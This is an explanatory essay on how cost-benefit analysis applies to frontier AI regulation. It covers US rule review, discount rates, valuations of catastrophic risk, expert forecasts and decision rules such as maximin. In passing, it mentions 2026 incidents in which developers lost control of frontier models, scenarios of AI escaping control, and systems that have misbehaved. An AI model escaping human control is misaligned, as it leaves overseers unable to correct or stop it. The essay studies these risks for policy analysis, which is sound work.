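# Cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI regulation under deep uncertainty

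## How governments weigh the costs and benefits of a rule

Cost-benefit analysis compares the expected costs and benefits of a policy in money, so that officials can rank the options. Governments use it for rules on matters such as car safety, drinking water and power stations. United States federal agencies have had to assess their major rules this way for more than forty years, and since 1993 they have done so under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866. An agency publishes the results in a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives guidance on the method in Circular A-4, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. The European Union and the United Kingdom prepare similar documents called impact assessments.

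Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule for frontier AI might require developers to test a model before release, guard it against theft or report accidents. The benefits of such a rule are the AI harms it prevents. Its costs include what companies spend to comply and the AI benefits it delays or prevents. The largest benefit and the largest cost are both hard to estimate. The main benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so analysts have no past cases to count. The main cost may be a medicine or product that is never made, which also leaves no record. Officials who use cost-benefit analysis to justify or reject AI rules therefore need to know how reliable it is when its two largest numbers are in dispute.

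### From the baseline to the net benefit

A rule might require developers to test every frontier model before release for its usefulness in making biological weapons. The analyst starts with a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. If the large developers would run most of these tests anyway, the analyst counts only the extra tests. That forecast is harder for AI than for seat belts, because company practice can change within months. When a rule carries out a new statute, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), issued by the acting head of OIRA, instructs agencies to use the world before the statute as the baseline.

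The agency next considers alternatives. It might ask developers only to report whatever tests they chose to run, or it might bring in outside evaluators or exempt smaller models. An analyst who examines only one option may show that it is better than doing nothing but miss a cheaper version that works nearly as well.

Then the analyst lists the effects and sorts them. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) suggests counting the inputs a rule requires, such as labour and materials, as costs, and the outcomes for people, such as fewer deaths, as benefits. An effect that offsets another goes in the same category with the opposite sign. Under this scheme, the engineers' hours are a cost of the testing rule, while deaths caused by a medicine arriving late are a negative benefit. The sorting doesn't change the net result, but it matters a good deal under the cost caps that President Trump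 introduced in 2025.

Unlike engineers' hours, lives have no market price, so agencies value prevented deaths using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, and each of them would pay $120 for that. The rule prevents one expected death, and the group would pay $12 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $12 million. The figure summarises what many people would pay for a little more safety, and is not the price of any particular person's life. Agencies have some latitude in choosing it, though Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran OIRA, has written that an agency using $1 million or $30 million would find it hard to justify that figure in court.

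Costs usually come early and benefits late, so the analyst applies a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits shrink for comparison with present ones. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today at a discount rate of r. For $1 billion of avoided harm this gives:

| Harm avoided after | Value today at 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $508 million | $744 million | $820 million |
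| 50 years | $34 million | $228 million | $372 million |
| 100 years | $1.2 million | $52 million | $138 million |

The choice among these discount rates matters little if the worst AI harms come within a decade, but using 2% instead of 7% raises the present value of harms to generations after 2100 by a factor of more than a hundred.

The net benefit is the sum, over all years, of discounted benefits minus discounted costs. The Environmental Protection Agency followed roughly these steps in October 2026 for a proposal to relax standards for oil and gas wells. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) starts with a baseline, covers compliance costs, emissions and health effects, and ends with a comparison of benefits and costs. Its summary gives the gain in economic surplus in dollars and lists the extra emissions in a separate table.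 When analysts leave an effect in its own units, the dollar total excludes it, and officials have to weigh it using their own judgment.

Robinson notes that analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some contain no figures for benefits. In a 2020 study of 167 economically significant rules, Cecot and Hahn found only 37 with numerical estimates of at least some costs and some benefits. So a frontier AI rule would not be unusual if the case for its benefits were largely qualitative.

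### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Multiplying a harm by its probability works well for road deaths, because crashes happen every day and analysts can estimate how many a new brake would prevent. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, people cannot establish or agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI and climate tipping points as examples. Farber argues that if two models of a danger have completely different implications, we probably do not understand the process behind it, and the truth may lie outside both.

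An agency that can estimate a small probability of catastrophe multiplies it by the harm the catastrophe would cause, as it would for any other risk. If it cannot estimate the probability, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows it to present a range of plausible scenarios without numerical odds, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. The agency may also consider more research before it issues the rule, especially if the decision involves irreversible or large upfront investments. Farber thinks scenarios are the right tool but finds the Circular's short passage on them much too thin, because it doesn't explain how to build them or what to do with the results. This criticism seems fair, since two agencies could follow the passage faithfully and reach opposite conclusions if only one included a scenario in which AI systems escape control.

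The Circular also recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large an unknown benefit must be to justify a rule's cost. Suppose a rule costs $600 million a year and lowers the risk of a financial crisis by an amount nobody can measure. If a crisis would cost $3 trillion, the rule breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of one by 1 in 5,000. Officials then have to judge whether a cut of that size is believable, which is easier than estimating the cut from scratch. The same calculation works for AI catastrophes, provided somebody can put a figure on the damage.

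OMB's 2023 rewrite of the Circular kept break-even analysis but made larger changes elsewhere, including to the discount rate. The 2003 text has agencies discount at 7% and 3%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB proposed a default of 1.7% in its draft and settled on 2.0%. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, had objected as a peer reviewer that OMB drew the draft figure from years when central banks were holding interest rates down. Cordes preferred about 3%, with a range from 2% to 4% or 5%. The British government derives its 3.5% rate from the Ramsey formula. It multiplies the expected growth rate of 2% by 1.0, a measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and adds 1.5% for pure impatience.

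When OMB revised Circular A-4 in 2023, it wanted agencies to make more use of certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that people would value as highly as an uncertain one. For a rule that works like insurance, it can be well above the expected value, because people will pay extra to avoid ruin. This makes it suitable for assessing rules against catastrophe, but the Manhattan Institute objected in *Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4* that agencies rarely produce such estimates and few academics have tried. The institute also urged OMB to keep the 2003 requirement for formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. LawAI, a legal research institute, asked OMB to make clear that the "important" effects an agency must consider include very unlikely catastrophic threats.

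The versions also differ on whose losses count. Under the 2003 text, agencies concentrate on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 revision gave agencies more room to count effects abroad. If an AI catastrophe crossed borders, agencies following the 2003 text would report the harm to most of its victims separately.

Hardly anyone used the 2023 Circular before it was revoked. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) gave its effective dates as 1 March 2024 for proposed rules and 1 January 2025 for most final ones. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the Circular and reinstate its predecessor. Cordes dates the rescission to January, while Dudley's *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) dates it to February.

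The 2003 version appears still to be in force in December 2026, and the wider system certainly is. OIRA's July list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses the $100 million threshold for economically significant rules, which President Biden had raised to $200 million. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports that in November Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center were still asking the White House to exempt tax rules from its cost-benefit mandate.

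### How far the analysis binds

An agency sends a significant draft rule to OIRA with its analysis, revises it in discussion with OIRA's staff, publishes it for comment, and usually goes through review again before issuing the final version. OIRA can return a rule or press the agency to withdraw it, but neither happens often. A 2022 study by Susan Dudley put withdrawals at about 6% of rules under review and returns at less than 1%. An agency can rework a withdrawn rule and submit it again. Practice also varies with the president. In 2001, under George W. Bush, OIRA returned 14 rules with public letters explaining why.

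These figures leave out the changes that agencies make quietly to get a rule through, or in advance because they expect objections. Even so, several observers doubt that the analysis has much influence on which rules agencies choose. Agencies often write it after they have chosen the rule. OIRA has a staff of about fifty, and when the president's advisers want a rule badly enough, they generally get it. Analysis seems to matter most for narrow technical rules, where analysts can model whether a slightly stricter or looser limit would do better. A broad duty on AI developers to manage catastrophic risk would be hard to adjust in this way.

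Opponents challenge most large rules in court. Agencies lose about 30% of these cases in a typical administration, mainly on questions of procedure or legal authority. Judges seldom examine the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. When they do, they ask whether it was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means whether the agency gave a sensible reason for each choice. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had not quantified that benefit. The judges wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable." Sunstein thinks a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive on similar grounds, even without a break-even analysis.

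A 2024 study drew on this evidence and concluded that cost-benefit analysis probably would not stop frontier AI rules in the United States. Its author calls the findings tentative, and many of them are based on conversations with, or writings by, two to four people. The legal setting they describe has also changed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Arbitrariness review is a separate matter, but judges who defer less to agencies on the meaning of statutes may come to defer less when reviewing rules for arbitrariness.

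### A cap on costs

President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revived the old Circular, but its larger change was to require agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. For fiscal year 2025, agencies also had to keep the total incremental cost of new rules, net of repeals, "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026 the director of OMB sets each agency a yearly cost allowance.

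A budget of this kind limits a rule's costs without comparing them with its benefits. Suppose the testing rule for AI models would cost developers $150 million and prevent expected harm worth $2 billion. It would easily pass under Executive Order 12866. Under the cap, the $2 billion isn't counted, and the agency needs ten repeals that together save at least $150 million. In a similar example from Clark, ten repeals save $200 million, which offsets a $150 million rule and leaves $50 million to bank for the next one. If those repeals also removed $1 billion worth of protection, the budget would not include that loss.

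Clark writes that agencies must still weigh a rule's benefits against its costs and issue it only if the benefits justify the costs. A new rule must also meet the offset requirement, so even one with very large net benefits can fail for lack of offsets.

The accounting rules also favor deregulation. They count only effects that agencies have traditionally classed as costs, using a 7% discount rate. But when an agency lifts a restriction and so allows new products, it may count the products' full value to buyers and sellers, minus fixed costs, as savings. Applied to AI, these rules would count the innovation regained by lifting a restriction but not the risk of catastrophe.

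The order exempts regulations that serve a national security function, but Clark sets two conditions for most of them. The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, and OIRA must agree that the agency has good cause to skip the usual notice and comment. A rule against AI-assisted weapons might meet the first condition, but the second looks harder to meet except in an emergency.

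It is unclear how much the cap will constrain agencies. A milder version in Trump's first term required two repeals per new rule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, later found that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined would probably have gone ahead anyway. The cap now requires ten repeals per new rule, and 702 cuts are planned, according to *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026). In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that agencies now overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back, which would be a failure under the old test as well as a result of the new one.

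Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, extended OIRA review to independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, many of which had done no cost-benefit analysis. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) required them to submit their rules to OIRA at every stage and to comply fully by 21 April 2025. The cost cap also applies to them. If the Federal Trade Commission wrote a significant rule for frontier AI developers today, it would have to show that the benefits justified the costs and find the offsets.

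## Estimating the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe

To show that a frontier AI rule was worth its cost, an agency would have to value a small reduction in the chance that a very large number of people die. A few economists and philosophers have tried this for AI, and most of their estimates support spending far more on prevention than governments do now. Those estimates depend heavily on the size of the risk and how much a given intervention would lower it, and nobody has measured either.

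### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a ten-year package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

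With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided. Avoiding them is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per death, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays everything up front and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points in the risk of catastrophe is more likely, and if they also use an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

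Shulman and Thornley's inputs are cautious, but their total combines three dangers. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, or about 1.85% per decade combined. AI makes up more than half of that risk, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. About $300 billion goes on pandemic defences. At their prices, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That's a low bar, but they don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve.

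The pandemic measures, unlike measures for AI, can also be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation concerns public spending, which costs a known sum, whereas a rule may also hold back useful products. They list very cautious regulation of technology as a burden on people alive today, who might miss out on cures. Their result therefore supports a research budget more directly than a testing requirement.

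### How much of GDP to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones looks at AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks what share of income, s, people should give up to make it safer. The best share satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by yearly consumption. For an average American, that is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction and a value of life of 180, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

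Jones then lets effectiveness vary with the amount spent. In the baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive now. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

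Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. In nearly every run, the best choice was either a very large programme or none, so the average is a poor guide to what a government should do. The split also depends on the ranges Jones chose.

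### How long to keep using AI

An earlier model is closer to the question a regulator faces, because it includes the growth society would give up by stopping AI use. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk δ of killing everyone. In this model, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times consumption per person, and this ratio rises as people grow richer.

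If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until the value-of-life ratio has risen from 6 to 10. Under log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, this requires a 55-fold rise in consumption, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below the value-of-life ratio, so society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but switching between them reverses the policy.

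Log utility is an ordinary assumption that corresponds to the 1.0 in the British government's discount formula. Jones prefers values of 2 or more, which cap the wellbeing that consumption can bring. With a value of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, society should use AI for only 4.5 years, gaining 57% in consumption and accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

Longer lives change the answer again. In a second version of the model, AI brings a single extinction risk at the outset, and Jones works out the highest risk worth taking:

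| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

More wealth is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but more years of life directly offset a risk of death. Halving the death rate is a very optimistic assumption, because it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a more modest forecast, though only for three diseases. The median expert in its survey expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

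### The case against using the probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on the existing estimates. Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Extinction through AI has no reference class, and the histories of extinct animals or the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes replace counting, as when astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. But no comparable theory covers the unknowns in AI, which are technical progress and governance.

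The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. With the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better.

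They also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to forecast its risks. Surveys give this some support. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers surveyed in 2023 with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was about 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

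Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't one. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

### Which side of the line

The best-known forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The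 institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

In Jones's 2025 model, this gap decides whether to spend anything at all. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the first dollar of spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below roughly 0.24% per decade, or 0.33% by Jones's simplified formula. Spreading each forecast evenly over the years to 2100 gives:

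| Median forecast | Chance by 2100 | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022: extinction | 3% | 0.39% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Experts, 2026: over 10% of people die, slow AI progress | 2% | 0.27% |
| Experts, 2026: over 10% of people die, rapid AI progress | 10% | 1.4% |

An official who trusted the experts' median estimate from 2022 would start a large programme, while one who trusted the superforecasters' median from that year would spend nothing.

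The newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. They are for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, so they are not directly comparable with those for extinction. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, an assumption that already looks dated. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

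A selfish person in Jones's models weighs the risk by their own chance of dying. If the catastrophe killed 10% of people, the rapid-progress figure would fall from 1.4% to 0.14% per decade, below the 0.24% threshold. The catastrophe would have to kill about a sixth of humanity for the figure to reach that threshold. So even under rapid progress, the case for spending depends on how many people such a catastrophe would kill.

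Spreading the risk evenly over time is a crude assumption, and the experts' answers contradict it. Under rapid progress, they put the risk at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. That places half of the century's risk before 2050 and implies a pace of more than 2% per decade over the next few years. Under slow progress, they put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, which is a slower pace than an even spread implies.

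Some researchers at AI companies give much higher estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, about forty times Jones's threshold. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Shendruk objects that such numbers make a claim without data sound scientific and authoritative. These are individual opinions, and an agency would struggle to justify using them instead of the survey medians.

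### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of forecasts in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman points out that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Governments also have to plan for nuclear escalation, which has hardly any precedents. And forecasts can track a changing danger. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers still disagreed about whether it would happen.

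The Ukraine example is weaker than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events. Hickman's objection to their policy advice is stronger. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks, "by how much?" Anyone who says a policy raises or lowers a risk is relying on some model of that risk. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued similarly that if the forecasts are unreliable, they can't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safe either, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

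Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. An agency that leaves catastrophe out of its totals because nobody can estimate the risk is in effect guessing that the benefit of reducing it is zero.

More evidence has emerged since 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security practitioners in 2026 for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of frontier models happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk"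 of irreversible loss of control very soon.

Such incidents weaken the claim that there is nothing to count. They show that developers can lose control of a model, at least briefly, and they may become a reference class for small accidents. But while physics links the frequency of small asteroid impacts to that of large ones, nobody yet knows how the frequency of minor AI incidents relates to the chance of one that people cannot stop. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar limit, since they can show that a model is able to help with an attack but not how often anyone will try or succeed.

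Forecasts of smaller disasters may prove more useful to an agency because they can be checked soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Together these answers imply a chance of about 30% by 2035. The forecast would still need refining for cost-benefit analysis, because its two thresholds represent very different losses. At $12 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $600 million, less than 1/150 of $100 billion.

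### How far a measure lowers the risk

The benefit of a rule depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, so even a reliable estimate of that probability would not be enough to calculate the benefit. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the change is especially hard to estimate for AI, because there is no clear baseline without safety work. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

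The existing calculations fill this gap with assumptions about effectiveness, which can matter as much as the estimate of the danger itself. Shulman and Thornley judge that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit the present evidence. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove only a tenth, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The risk below which no spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to about 1.6% per decade, which is above both medians from the 2022 tournament.

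A newer model, from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), deals with regulation directly. In it, a regulator makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. In both cases, the cumulative hazard over the period falls by about half. That result follows from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, and Gan describes the figures as a scenario built from risk judgments. An agency assessing a testing rule would need its own estimate of how much testing lowers the risk, since none of these models provides one.

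## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

An agency that cannot estimate how much a testing rule would lower the risk of catastrophe can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much the rule would have to lower that risk for the benefits to equal the costs. The required reduction is very small because a catastrophe would do so much harm, but even a modest delay to AI's benefits can make it much larger.

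### Break-even in both directions

Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs imply that a catastrophe would kill about 183 million Americans, a loss of $1,283 trillion at $7 million per death. Discounting at 7% over ten years reduces the loss to about $652 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion therefore pays for itself if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in a million.

The same arithmetic can count against the rule. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10% of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year. A rule that delayed this by one month would result in 25,000 more deaths. Without discounting, that is equivalent to raising the chance of catastrophe by 0.014 percentage points. Both calculations are illustrations, because nobody has shown that AI will prevent a tenth of deaths or that a $1 billion rule would lower the risk by any particular amount.

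On these assumptions, delay costs far more than compliance. At $7 million per life, $1 billion is worth about 143 lives, which AI this beneficial would save in just over four hours. Longer delays need much larger cuts in risk to offset them:

| Delay to AI's health benefits | US lives lost | Cut in catastrophe risk that offsets them |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 820 | 1 in 220,000 |
| One week | 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |
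| One month | 25,000 | 1 in 7,300 |
| One year | 300,000 | 1 in 610 |

If the catastrophe were extinction, a rule that caused a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be justified. The superforecasters' 2022 median implies a total risk of only 0.05% per decade, so even a rule that eliminated the risk for a decade would not justify the delay. On the AI experts' median of 0.39% per decade, a rule lasting a decade would have to remove nearly a quarter of the risk.

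Holding back one model for a month may delay medical advances by less than a month, because researchers can keep using older models and rival developers may release their own. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it changes the risk and how long it actually delays the benefits. An agency would learn more by studying those two quantities than by refining its estimate of compliance costs.

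Break-even analysis also needs limits on the unknown benefit. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule should go ahead whatever the odds within that range. But if a technology's benefits and harms could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, the method gives no answer.

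### Working without agreed odds

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the 2004 book *Catastrophe* that governments should put costs on extreme risks even when they don't know the probabilities. One of Posner's methods, inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability that would justify the spending. If a government spent $100 million a year to remove the whole risk of the $1,283 trillion catastrophe, it would be acting as if the yearly risk were about 1 in 13 million. Officials who think the risk is higher have a reason to spend more. Posner also suggested looking for a "tolerable window", a range of precaution between clearly too little and clearly too much.

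Farber recommends α-maxmin, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst plausible outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome, α, expresses how pessimistic the official wants to be. In Farber's example, one model of a decision predicts $1 billion of harm, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Leaving risk aversion aside, the harm is valued at 10α + (1 − α) billion dollars. A rule that prevented the harm at a cost of $4 billion would pass if α were above one third.

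Elected officials can understand α and defend the value they choose, but they also have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to include, which is a judgment about probability. For AI, the candidates include extinction and the end of most disease, so this decision could matter more than the choice of α.

Analysts use robust decision making, a technique from the research organisation RAND, to look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures. They run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign the policy and run the model again. The technique suits AI regulation in principle because nobody has to settle on one forecast. But analysts still need a model of how each rule affects the danger, and no such model is widely accepted.

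Officials can also make a rule easier to change. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with real options, meaning chances to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. They favour caution because the potential harm is close to existential. A reporting rule suits this approach because it produces some of the evidence officials would need before tightening or dropping it. The option to wait is worth less if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

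None of these methods helps if no agency proposes a rule. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that OIRA examines the rules agencies send it but not their decisions to do nothing, even though inaction is more likely than a rule to worsen catastrophic risks. Livermore wants OIRA to lead a regular search for worthwhile precautions, including research subsidies and new laws. OIRA has a precedent in the "prompt letters" it sent under George W. Bush, some of which urged agencies to address risks they had neglected.

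### Avoiding the worst outcome

Under the maximin rule, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended this rule for situations in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic.

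Sunstein thinks maximin can be rational under these conditions and rejects the common objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion. That objection relies on probabilities, which by assumption nobody has. The greater difficulty is that taking precautions usually means giving up something people care about. Suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it to avoid a loss that is trivial for a large economy. A society that followed the rule for every possible catastrophe might also have no money left to address serious dangers with a 90% chance of happening.

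Maximin therefore fails, in Sunstein's view, when removing the worst case imposes high costs, gives up possible "miracles" or creates new risks of unknown probability. All three could apply to AI, since a strict national rule might be expensive, slow the search for cures and push development to countries that take fewer precautions. Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

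Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, goes further and calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that warrants maximin. The Lawfare article replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for policy. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, higher than the 5% median among researchers surveyed in 2023. He also argues that experts can roughly estimate the danger by multiplying three probabilities. They can judge the chance of superhuman AI from past progress, the chance of misalignment from systems that have already misbehaved, and the chance of extinction from what humans and invasive animals have done to other species.

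This argument is in some tension with the case for maximin. If the rough total is good enough to use, officials can weigh expected harms in the ordinary way, and if it isn't, they need another reason to call the risk substantial. In a middle position, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, people know only that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%. That would be enough to show that the threat is realistic and to run the break-even test at both ends of the range.

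Tokson says less about Rawls's condition on gains. He accepts that lost innovation could make a rule unjustified, but when he states maximin he considers only whether regulation reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. The omission matters little for his main example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that month. Tokson describes the bill as imposing basic safety requirements, and if they were cheap, adopting them would have sacrificed little. The case for a long halt to AI development is weaker, because people who expect large medical benefits care a great deal about what they would give up.

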